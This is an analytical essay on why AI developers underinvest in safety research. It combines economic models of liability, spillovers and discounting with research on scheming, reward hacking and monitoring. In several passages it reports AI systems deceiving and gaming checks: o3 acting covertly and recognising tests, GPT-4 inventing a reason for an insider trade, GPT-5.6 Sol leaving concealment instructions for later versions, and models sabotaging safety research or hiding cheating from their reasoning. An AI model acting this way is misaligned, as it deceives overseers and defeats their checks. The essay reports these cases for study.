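A model is scheming when it hides its aims from its developers in order to pursue them later. Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, worked with OpenAI in 2025 to train models not to act covertly. OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in 13% of test runs before the training and 0.4% after it. This training has some commercial benefit, since customers don't want an agent that lies about having finished its work.

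In November 2026 OpenAI gave Apollo a larger task. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months inside the company looking for evidence that training encouraged models to subvert their developers, that strong tests can bring out such behaviour, or that models have already tried it during internal use. The team will also assess whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

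OpenAI is giving the team computing power and its researchers' time, but the benefit to OpenAI is mostly political. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI tied the work to its commitments under an accord with the White House. But thezvi argues that the agreement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

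### Provably safe design

Researchers working on provably safe design want to define a safe outcome mathematically, then build a system with a proof that its risk stays below a chosen limit. Such a proof would give a positive reason to trust the system, whereas tests can only show that nobody has yet found a dangerous behaviour. A proof is very hard to produce for present models because nobody understands in enough detail how they reach their answers. Other researchers in this area study "agent foundations", the mathematics of ideas such as agency and optimisation.

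Work on provably safe AI earns a developer almost nothing now, and the first such systems would probably be simpler and less capable than their rivals. Public money has made up for some of the missing private investment. Delaney and colleagues mention £59 million from ARIA, a British government research agency. They also note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the main organization researching agent foundations, had moved away from the subject because it doubted that results would come in time.

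One modest version of the idea already has a commercial use. In CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, a model writes a plan using only the user's request. An ordinary program then carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from, so a hidden instruction in an email cannot change the plan. The design completed 77% of a set of office tasks with provable security, while an unprotected system completed 84%. A bank might accept that drop in exchange for the security. But the proof covers only how data moves, and would not reveal a planning model with bad aims.

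| Technique | What it earns or saves now | What waits for higher capability |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Answers that people prefer | Little, since raters lose track of harder work |
| Filters and robustness | Agents that businesses dare to connect to their systems | Blocking help with attacks that weaker models could not assist |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Evidence for regulators and large customers | Tests strict enough to stop a release |
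| Interpretability | Debugging and some scientific findings | Finding a hidden aim behind good behaviour |
| Fixes for reward hacking | Code that does what the customer asked | Preventing tricks that no reviewer recognises |
| Readable chains of thought | Debugging and monitoring | Readable reasoning when another kind would be cheaper |
| Scalable oversight | Cheaper grading of answers | Sound judgement of work that no expert can check |
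| Misaligned test models | Very little | Knowing which techniques remove hidden aims |
| Detection of scheming | Fewer false reports of finished work | Catching a model that plans around its tests |
| Provably safe design | Protection from hidden instructions, in a limited form | Trust that does not depend on finding failures first |

The premise that benefits appear only at high capability best fits misaligned test models and the ambitious forms of provably safe design. The other techniques bring some benefits early, but assessing each technique as a whole would hide how little the part that deals with the worst harms helps at first.

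### What developers published

If early benefits guide research, developers should publish most on the techniques that help their products. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to one category, considered whether reputation, regulation or usefulness gave companies a reason to do that kind of work, and made tentative predictions from this.

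| Category | Papers | Share | Expected effort by companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Mostly sustained |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Mostly sustained |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Mostly sustained |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Mostly sustained |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Continued neglect |
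| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Some increase |
| Misaligned test models | 1 | 1% | Continued neglect |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Continued neglect |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | Some increase |

The four largest categories, which all have fairly clear commercial uses, account for 69 of the 80 papers. The count leaves out unpublished work, and companies have good reason to keep robustness research private, since it could help attackers. The search also missed some published work, including DeepMind's papers on how groups of AI agents cooperate.

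Developers have since done much more work with misaligned test models than the forecast implied. In addition to the hidden-objective exercise, Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* in November 2025. OpenAI researchers studied models that became broadly untrustworthy after training on bad advice in a narrow subject. Delaney and colleagues had acknowledged that Anthropic might continue such work despite the general incentives, but OpenAI's interest is harder to reconcile with their prediction.

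Multi-agent safety stayed small for longer. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, argued that very high capability might first emerge from many cooperating agents and would need market-like rules to keep it safe. OpenAI started practical work on multi-agent safety once the failure had serious consequences. After the Hugging Face incident, it began using its strongest models to test whether they could contact other agents they were meant to be isolated from.

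The forecast for safety by design has held up best. Even CaMeL, the nearest exception, adds protection around an ordinary model without replacing it. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers the whole research field, including universities, reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Over the same years, robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. The paper links the shift to the arrival of chat models, but warns that shares are unstable for any year with fewer than 50 papers.

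These examples show that developers did the work, but not what share of their safety papers since 2024 it makes up. They also count against a simple reading of the premise. Either test models began to benefit developers sooner than Delaney and colleagues expected, or some developers funded them without a clear return. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of founders and staff out of their analysis, and those values may explain part of the gap.

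### What buyers and investors pay for

Most of the private money has gone to securing AI products that companies already use. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists several purchases by security firms. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI for \$650 million, Cisco paid an estimated \$500 million for Robust Intelligence, and CrowdStrike bought Pangea for \$260 million. Some of these prices are uncertain, and Software Strategies Blog (2026) puts Protect AI nearer \$500 million.

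AI developers have started buying too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in March to buy Promptfoo, which helps large businesses find security faults in AI models during development. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into its platform for managing corporate agents. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but Promptfoo had raised more than \$23 million, according to SecurityWeek.

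Testing attracts smaller sums. Gray Swan, a company that grew out of AI safety research at Carnegie Mellon University, announced a \$40 million funding round in May (Gray Swan, 2026). It has more than 20 customers, and 11 recent system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models) cite its evaluations. Gray Swan also sells businesses protection against prompt injection and data theft, so investors are not backing only the tests used to decide whether a frontier model is safe to release.

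The most surprising valuation is in interpretability, where Goodfire raised \$150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of \$1.25 billion. (SVDaily's headline gives a lower figure, but its text agrees with the company.) That summer, OpenAI's leaders talked to Goodfire repeatedly while their staff tried to understand why OpenAI's models had caused security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

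The sum OpenAI discussed was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, citing The Information, says the talks ended without a deal because Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent and selling to several developers might be worth more in the long run. In November Goodfire agreed to place researchers inside OpenAI to watch models for unexpected behaviour during training.

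The Goodfire episode is good evidence that a safety technique can become valuable earlier than sceptics expect. After a model misbehaved, an explanation of why it did so became valuable to OpenAI. The episode is weaker evidence about techniques for harms that have not happened yet, and Goodfire's investors can also expect income from drug research and better models. Anthropic had invested \$1 million in Goodfire in 2025, a small amount for a company of its size.

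### Failures that appear early in weak form

One objection to the premise is that most dangers of highly capable AI already exist in milder forms. If so, a developer that fixes the mild form earns money today and learns how to fix the severe one. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it within days. Flattery is a mild form of a more serious danger, that AI will tell people what they want to hear about matters they cannot check.

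Early forms of deception have also appeared. In a 2023 simulation, GPT-4 played a stock trader, made a profitable trade on inside information, and invented a reason for it when its manager asked. More recently, The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions for its later versions to hide errors and unwanted behaviour from users. One version of the model was helping another to conceal things, though the instructions did not depend on any grand aim.

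Many AI failures cost firms money before capability is high. For example, a firm that relies on an agent's reports loses money when they are false, so a technique that makes the reports honest has buyers long before any model could plan a disaster. These failures also give researchers real examples to work on, which makes it easier to tell useful techniques from speculative ones.

Early evidence of a problem does not ensure that developers will fix it, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and it calls for stronger incentives for developers to adopt them. Some dangers may also have no mild version that costs anyone money. For example, a model that can barely explain how to make a pathogen does not harm its customers, and one that explains it better may not harm them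 either.

### Whether hard tasks require scalable oversight

Developers may also need scalable oversight to make models more capable. Suppose a developer wants a model that designs bridges better than any engineer. If engineers cannot tell which of two designs is better, they cannot reward the better one, and the model stops improving. The developer would then have a reason to invest in a method that judges designs reliably, because income from the better designs would depend on it.

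Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, describe a version of this view in which scalable oversight is late-stage capability work. They list it among intuitive arguments they call dubious, because they want researchers to settle such questions by measurement. If the view is right, developers will fund scalable oversight as part of ordinary product development, and it hardly belongs among the techniques whose benefits appear only at high capability.

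A developer might still obtain the capability without the oversight. Models can apply skills learned on tasks that people can check to tasks that people cannot check. They can also learn from flawed feedback. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained GPT-4 on answers from a far weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above the weaker model.

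An AI model can be very good at designing bridges without being honest. Good average performance is enough to sell most designs, but safety may depend on the rare case in which a model has a reason to hide a defect. Developers will probably pay for the oversight that training requires. The argument about benefits that appear only at high capability concerns the extra oversight needed to catch those rare cases.

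### How closely safety scores follow capability

Ren and colleagues tried to measure how much of what researchers call safety comes with capability anyway. They first arranged the scores of $m$ language models on $b$ capability tests in a table $B$, and rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. If $PC_1$ is the list of weights, the capability score of model $i$ is

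$$\text{Capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models. The researchers ranked 26 chat models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, which gives a standard for a high correlation.

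| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering hard questions, used in oversight research | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Answering hard questions, used in oversight research | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
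| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Avoiding flattery | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. A developer can raise its scores on those tests by training a larger model, then present the improvement as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they recommend reporting how closely each new safety test correlates with capability.

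When a safety property correlates strongly with capability, it comes with the next product whether or not anybody pays for safety research. Negative correlations matter more for the premise. Among these models, the more capable ones flattered users more and knew more that could help someone make weapons, so preventing these harms took separate work. Flattery bothers enough customers to give developers a reason to do that work, but weapons knowledge mostly endangers people who aren't their customers.

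The oversight results show less than they seem to because GPQA and QuALITY measure how well a model answers questions, while an oversight experiment measures how much better a judge does with help than without it. A larger model can score higher on both datasets without helping anyone check its answers. Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, was among the most capable models in the study, and newer models may behave differently. The study excluded interpretability because the field had no well-established tests.

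### Paying for the symptoms that customers can see

Even if most failures show up early, customers pay to remove the ones they notice. Suppose a coding model cheats on 100 of 10,000 jobs, and customers detect 90 of the cheats and miss 10. Repair A cuts both kinds by nine-tenths, leaving 9 visible cheats and 1 hidden one. Repair B removes all the visible cheats but none of the hidden ones. Customers prefer B because they see no cheats after it, although it leaves ten times as many hidden cheats as A.

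Training experiments have already produced something like repair B. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it stopped writing about it but often kept cheating. In Anthropic's study of reward hacking, a model that learned to cheat in coding exercises also sabotaged safety research in 12% of the tests for it. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but some of the bad behaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. The fall in o3's covert actions after training is ambiguous because the trained model recognised more often that it was in a test, and recognising a test made it act covertly less often.

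A fix that goes deeper than visible behavior can also take little effort. Anthropic found that when it told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises, the model still cheated but mostly did not go on to sabotage. The change added little more than a sentence to the prompt. A developer that already cares about hidden failures would adopt it at once, but customers would have little reason to ask for it because they would see the same cheating as before.

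## Why the value of averted harm rarely reaches the investor

The social value of a precaution is the fall in the probability of a harm multiplied by the loss the harm would cause. If the precaution lowers the probability from $p_0$ to $p_1$ and the loss would be $L$, society gains $(p_0 - p_1)L$. Whoever pays for the precaution gains

$$s\,(p_0 - p_1)\,L$$

where $s$ is the captured share.

Suppose a technique costs \$200 million and cuts the chance of a \$100 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. Society's expected gain is 0.5% of \$100 billion, or \$500 million, which is well above the cost. But a developer must capture 40% of that gain to break even, and one that captures less will not invest in the technique unless it has another motive.

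A company that prevents a disaster gains financially only if it avoids a loss of its own or if customers pay more for a safer product. The argument's third premise is that these two gains together are usually a small share of the social value of preventing the disaster.

### Harm to people outside the sale

Sellers have a reason to prevent accidents that hurt their customers even without liability law, because customers who expect trouble pay less or buy elsewhere. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes these product accidents, such as an AI coding agent introducing a bug that shuts down the company using it, from accidents that hurt third parties. For example, a model still in testing might copy itself to outside servers and commit several major cybercrimes before anyone stopped it. The victims of those crimes aren't the developer's customers, so they can't respond by paying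 less or buying elsewhere, and the developer would bear their losses mainly through liability law.

Victims must prove who caused the harm to recover anything. Suppose they would succeed in three cases out of ten. Even a developer rich enough to pay in full would then save only \$150 million by adopting the technique, which is less than the technique costs. But if customers bore \$40 billion of the \$100 billion harm and knew it, their payments for protection could cover the cost without any lawsuit.

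### Spillovers to rivals

A rival can often copy a safety technique from a published paper or hire someone who knows how it works. Suppose four developers each account for a quarter of the risk of the \$100 billion harm, and all of them adopt a technique that one of them paid to develop. Even if the courts work perfectly, that developer saves only \$125 million in damages, and the other \$375 million in savings spills over to its rivals.

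The investor could keep the technique secret or charge rivals for it. Secrecy leaves the other three systems as dangerous as before, so it eliminates most of the social value as well as the spillover. Charging works better for complicated software than for an idea that can be stated in one sentence, such as Anthropic's change to the training prompt.

Larger developers also have more reason to fund safety research, because the research costs the same however many people use the result. If a \$60 million project saves \$1 in accident costs per user, a single developer with 100 million users will fund it, but four developers with 25 million users each will not unless they split the cost.

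An AI accident as notorious as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 would damage the whole industry's reputation. This kind of spillover gives each developer a reason to help its rivals be careful, but each would prefer that someone else paid for it.

### Accidents that buyers never see

A customer can compare two AI models' speed and price in an afternoon, but comparing their disaster rates is much harder. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and another, which has paid for the technique, has a 0.5% chance. The first has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster, and the second about 95%. Telling them apart reliably would take thousands of years of accident records.

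*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews literature on economic models of product safety, in which sellers take less care when buyers can see less of it. Reputation restores some of that care, but it works less well when many similar firms compete.

Safety tests could give buyers the information that accident records lack. However, Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer that has halved its risk may therefore struggle to prove it, and a less careful rival may publish results that look similar.

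### Losses larger than the company

Even a perfect court cannot take more from a company than it has. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof" problem, in which someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it.

Suppose the developer in the example is worth \$10 billion. A \$100 billion harm would wipe it out, but so would a \$10 billion harm, and its owners can lose no more than the company is worth. Cutting the chance of disaster by half a percentage point is therefore worth \$50 million to them and \$500 million to society. If $W$ is the company's worth and there are no other leaks, the captured share is

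$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{W}{L}\right)$$

which is 10% here. The developer turns the technique down, and would do so at any worth below \$40 billion.

Precautions that limit the size of a disaster reward investors even less. A technique that left the probability at 1% but cut the harm from \$100 billion to \$50 billion would also be worth \$500 million to society. The owners of the \$10 billion developer would gain nothing from it, because a disaster of either size would ruin them. Methods for catching and shutting down a misbehaving agent early work partly by limiting the size of the harm.

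Limited assets can also make precautions slightly cheaper for a developer, as the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990, because victims cannot later collect money the developer has already spent on safety. The discount is negligible when the disaster is rare. If the developer spends \$200 million on safety and a 0.5% chance of ruin remains, the discount is worth \$1 million.

The risk of bankruptcy can make a company more or less careful, depending on what is likely to bankrupt it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company mainly at risk from lawsuits may take more care than is efficient, because its owners would lose future profits as well as present assets. In the same model, a company more likely to fail for lack of profit takes even less care than it would under the judgment-proof problem alone. A start-up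 losing billions of dollars a year is more like the second company.

Evidence that the problem affects real companies comes mostly from studies of environmental damage. Judson Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post bonds against such damage. Some small producers with poor environmental records closed, and environmental outcomes improved sharply. One would expect both changes if those producers had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid paying for the damage.

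Whether an AI developer could pay the damages for a harm it caused depends on the developer and the size of the harm. In 2025 *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considered a liability of \$20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay it. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors just after a disaster.

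Those judgements quickly became outdated. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about \$1.4 trillion. The owners of a company worth that much would bear the full loss from a \$100 billion liability, so limited liability alone no longer explains why such a developer would refuse the technique. They would bear only about 14% of a \$10 trillion harm, however, and no court could collect damages for human extinction.

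### How much to spend on one's own losses

A company that captures the whole benefit of a precaution should usually still spend much less than the loss it expects. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list.

In their model, $v$ is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company adds no security. $L$ is now the potential loss multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, so the expected loss is $vL$. Spending $z$ lowers the chance of a successful attack to $S(z,v)$, and the company chooses $z$ to maximise

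$$[v - S(z,v)]\,L - z$$

It keeps spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb tried two families of curves for $S$, namely $v/(\alpha z+1)^{\beta}$ and $v^{\alpha z+1}$. In both, the best amount to spend never exceeds $1/e$, or about 37%, of the expected loss. A simpler curve with the same limit shows where the number comes from. Let each dollar remove a constant fraction of the remaining risk, so that $S = v e^{-kz}$. The best amount is then $\ln(kvL)/k$, and as a fraction of the expected loss it is

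$$\frac{z^*}{vL} = \frac{\ln x}{x}, \qquad x = kvL$$

Here $x$ is the rate at which the first dollar of spending reduces the expected loss. The fraction peaks at $1/e$ when $x = e$. It is smaller when security works better than that, because the company needs less of it, and also when security works worse, because less of it is worth buying. When $x$ is 1 or lower, the company should spend nothing.

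Under the same formula, spending depends strongly on the captured share. Suppose each \$50 million of safety work halves the chance of the \$100 billion harm, which starts at 1%. Society expects to lose \$1 billion and would do best to spend about \$190 million, which brings the chance down to 0.07%. The \$10 billion developer expects to lose only \$100 million, so it would spend about \$24 million and leave the chance at 0.72%. A developer with a captured share below about 7% would spend nothing.

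The assumptions behind Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit suit a customer list better than a dangerous AI system. They model one threat, in a single period, to a risk-neutral company that counts only its own losses, and they explicitly exclude catastrophic losses. They also assume that the first dollar reduces risk and that each further dollar reduces it by less. A safety technique may need years of research before it reduces any risk, in which case it may be sensible to spend either nothing or a large sum.

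The limit also fails for some curves that meet Gordon and Loeb's own conditions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs curves on which the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss, or close to 100% if one smoothness condition is relaxed. These curves describe threats that a fixed budget can remove almost completely. If \$99 removes an expected loss of \$100 and every smaller sum removes only a proportionate share, a company should spend the whole \$99. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 follow-up, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov have extended the 37% rule to many other curves, but it can fail outside Lelarge's assumptions.

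A developer that spends 20% of its expected loss on safety is therefore not necessarily underinvesting. The \$200 million technique costs 20% of society's expected loss, well under the limit, but twice the \$10 billion developer's expected loss, so that developer would refuse it on any of these curves.

### Why a cure can earn more than prevention

A precaution can earn too little even when buyers bear all the harm and know their own risks. *Preventives Versus Treatments* (Kremer and Snyder, 2015) explains this with the example of a drug company that has 100 potential customers and a disease that does \$100 of harm to each person who catches it. The company can develop a preventive or a treatment. Both work perfectly and cost nothing to manufacture.

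If 100 people each have a 19% risk of catching a disease, a company can sell a preventive to all of them for \$19 each, or a treatment for \$100 to the 19 who are likely to fall ill. It earns \$1,900 either way. Now suppose that 10 people are certain to catch the disease and the other 90 have a 10% risk. The average risk is still 19%, but the company cannot tell the two groups apart and has to charge everyone the same price.

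| Product | Price | Expected buyers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | \$100 | 19 | \$1,900 |
| Preventive, for high-risk people only | \$100 | 10 | \$1,000 |
| Preventive, for everyone | \$10 | 100 | \$1,000 |

Everyone who is already ill will pay \$100 for a cure. Healthy people will pay for prevention only in proportion to their risk, so a company that charges a high price loses most of them, while a low price brings in less than those at high risk would have paid. If the preventive costs just over \$1,000 to develop and the treatment just under \$1,900, the company develops the treatment, and society spends almost \$900 more than necessary. If the treatment instead costs just over \$1,900, the company develops neither product.

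The gap grows when a few people have a high risk and many have a low one. Adding 900 people with a 1% risk brings in another \$900 from the treatment but nothing from the preventive. VoxEU's *Vaccines, drugs and Zipf distributions* represents drug revenue as the whole area under a curve of people's risks, and vaccine revenue as only a rectangle that fits inside that area.

Kremer and Snyder estimate that an HIV vaccine in the United States would earn 26% as much as a treatment, or 38% after allowing for the generally lower incomes of people at higher risk. The gap would be much smaller for human papillomavirus, which is far more common. They also find that companies were up to 40 percentage points less likely to have developed a vaccine for diseases with signs of concentrated risk, but no less likely to have developed a drug. The bias can favor vaccines instead if people learn how severe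 their case is only after they fall ill, because sellers of the treatment are then the ones who face customers with very different needs.

Some AI safety work responds to problems that have already occurred, such as investigating a breach or retraining a model that has misbehaved. OpenAI became interested in buying Goodfire after its own models had caused security breaches, when it already knew it needed the help.

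The drug result probably applies only partly to AI. Developers negotiate separate prices with large customers and can see how much those customers use their models, so they can charge a bank more than a small shop. Unequal risk also matters less when a disaster would strike everyone, because there are no low-risk buyers who would refuse to pay. The main obstacle then is that each buyer would rather let the others pay for the protection.

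### When the buyer bears the harm

Safety sells best when accidents cost the buyer money, as they do in Tsoy's model of an AI provider and competing client firms such as travel agencies. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer. Each firm then bargains with it over a fee, chooses how much safety training to add using its own data, and decides how much to produce. A firm's cost per unit of output is

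$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the provider's safety data and $k$ is the firm's own. Accidents cost more when $b$ is larger, and extra data reduces them faster when $\beta$ is larger. Because general data helps a travel agency less than its own records do, $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. The accident term has the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's curves.

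Each firm has a target level of safety and adds whatever the provider has not supplied. Competition raises that target, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others. If five firms sell products halfway along Tsoy's scale of similarity and $\beta$ is 1, Tsoy's formulas give a target about 50% above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. That target is slightly below the best level for firms and consumers together, but with eight firms it would be slightly above.

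The provider has weaker reasons to invest. In the main version of the model, it bears no accident costs, so it profits from safety only through higher fees, which it negotiates after it has already spent the money. If it has half the bargaining power and charges by subscription, its captured share is 50%.

However, the provider's spending can fall by more than half. With $\rho$ at 0.5, the provider buys only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, provided the firms would add some training of their own either way. The finished products are no less safe in that case, since the firms make up the difference. But the firms pay more, because each does separately what the provider could have done once for all of them. Together they would be willing to pay the provider to do more, but they don't arrange this when each negotiates separately.

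The model covers only lower-impact errors that become rarer as training data grows. For these, private incentives can produce a good deal of safety. If a harm fell entirely on strangers and never reached a court, $b$ would be zero, and neither the provider nor the firms would spend anything to prevent it.

### Prices and a shared catastrophe

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models a catastrophe that hits every company at once. Companies in the model give computing capacity to AI agents, and each agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming an evaluation. The agent's objective combines the company's expected profit with a score on the unauthorised task.

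Ordinary prices discourage this diversion. If agents everywhere divert more capacity, companies have less useful AI work and want fewer employees to work alongside it. Wages fall, so each remaining unit of useful AI work earns more profit. Since profit is part of the agents' objective, they divert less than they would at the old wage.

Diversion also makes a common loss more likely, in which every company loses part of its output. Pinter assumes that this loss reduces profits but doesn't affect the agents' scores. As the loss becomes more likely, useful work becomes less attractive to an agent relative to the unauthorised task, so the agent diverts more capacity, which further increases the chance of a loss. This feedback disappears if the loss reduces scores and profits in the same proportion.

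In one illustrative case, where the common loss destroys 99% of output, the economy can settle with agents diverting either about 3% of capacity or about 87%. The chance of the loss is roughly 14% in the first outcome and 99% in the second. Pinter also asked frontier AI models for plausible numbers, and their central answers led to a single outcome with relatively little diversion. This is weak evidence because it relies on AI models to judge how far companies can trust AI agents. Wages also have a protective effect only if the agent's objective includes profit, since an agent with no stake in profit would divert everything it could, whatever happened to wages.

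Each company in the model is one of a very large number, so its own agents barely change the common risk, and its owners take that risk as given. They capture almost none of the value of reducing it. This assumption exaggerates the problem for the few developers that train the most capable AI models, but it fairly describes the many companies that use them.

Pinter then lets owners pay for verification that makes their agents less inclined to divert capacity. If every company buys more verification and keeps the same AI capacity, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents undo part of the improvement. People can still end up better off if all companies together move a little money from AI capacity to verification, because this lowers the common risk without reducing useful production. A company that did this alone would bear the full cost of its shift and leave the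 common risk almost unchanged.

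## What lateness does to investment, and when waiting is reasonable

Any sensible investor puts less money into a benefit that arrives later. A careful government would prefer a flood barrier finished in three years to an equally good one finished in eighteen, because the earlier one would protect people for fifteen more years. The fourth premise, that lateness itself lowers investment, is therefore true, but it is a problem only if private investors discount late benefits more steeply than society should.

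*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) gives two reasons why firms might. First, managers may care more about this year's results than the owners' long-run interests justify. Second, a patent may expire before the firm can sell much of its product. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file when they discover a compound, since a rival might otherwise patent it first. A drug that then spends 18 years in trials has two years of protection left.

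In their model, a product reaches the market after $k$ years with probability $p$. Society values each year's benefit at $\delta$ times the year before, which allows for interest and for the chance that something better replaces the product. The company uses $\eta\delta$ instead, where $\eta$ is below 1 if it is too impatient, and copies wipe out its profit when the patent expires in year $T$. The discounted number of useful years is then

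$$Y_{\text{society}} = \frac{p\,\delta^{k}}{1-\delta}, \qquad Y_{\text{company}} = p\,\frac{(\eta\delta)^{k} - (\eta\delta)^{T}}{1-\eta\delta}$$

If $\eta$ is 1 and the patent never expires, the two are equal, and a delay lowers both by the same proportion. Otherwise, a delay lowers the company's figure by a larger proportion. Suppose society values each year 5% less than the one before and an impatient company values it 10% less. The table compares a drug that takes 18 years to reach the market with an equally useful one that takes three.

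| Who is deciding | Value of the 18-year drug relative to the 3-year drug |
|---|---|
| Society | 46% |
| Impatient company with a permanent patent | 21% |
| Patient company with a 20-year patent | 8% |
| Impatient company with a 20-year patent | 5% |

Ordinary discounting removes about half the value here, and nobody should object to that. The expiring patent does most of the remaining damage.

Few AI safety techniques depend on patents, but a developer's advantage from a technique can expire much as a patent does. If a developer publishes a method four years before any system needs it, rivals can use that time to copy it before the developer earns anything from it.

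Discounting matters less when the wait is short. At 15% a year, a two-year wait removes only about a quarter of a benefit's value. If very capable systems are two or three years away, impatience is a poor explanation for neglecting safety research, and the shortage of time to do the research is a much bigger problem.

### Cancer trials as a test

Nobody keeps a list of the drugs that companies decided not to develop, so it is hard to show that delay deterred the companies. Budish and colleagues chose to study cancer because doctors classify it by organ and stage, which gives a list of patient groups who could benefit from research, whether or not anyone is doing it. How long those patients survive also predicts how long a trial will take, because regulators usually want evidence that a drug extends life.

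Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 illustrate the difference. One tested a treatment for cancer that had already spread. It followed patients for a median of about 13 months and took three years, and a private company funded it. The other tested a treatment for cancer still confined to the prostate. It followed patients for a median of nine years and took 18 years, with funding from the US National Cancer Institute.

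The researchers matched trials registered between 1973 and 2011 to survival records for 201 combinations of cancer and stage. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, who had a five-year survival rate of about 10%. Roughly 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancer, whose survival rate was about 70%, and only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Across the combinations, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients did not weaken the pattern.

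That pattern alone does not show that delay deters companies, because early cancers might be scientifically harder to treat, or patients might want the drugs less. Budish and colleagues tested these explanations with surrogate endpoints, early measurements that regulators accept in place of survival. For leukaemias and lymphomas, these are blood cell counts and related measures, so a trial can be short even if patients live for many years.

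Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. Among blood cancers, unlike other cancers, longer survival did not go with fewer trials. Where patients died quickly, so that a surrogate endpoint saved little time, blood cancers and other cancers had about the same number of trials. This counts against the idea that blood cancers are simply easier to study. From the same comparison, the researchers estimate that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises research investment by between 7% and 23%.

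Society would also do more research if research took less time, so showing that companies overreact to delay required comparing private trials with publicly funded ones. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher, which tends to make trials longer, was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials but about 13% fewer private ones. Public money paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted over 20 years and had a known sponsor, except six whose dates are probably misprints. All six drugs that American regulators had approved for preventing cancer relied on either a surrogate endpoint or public funding.

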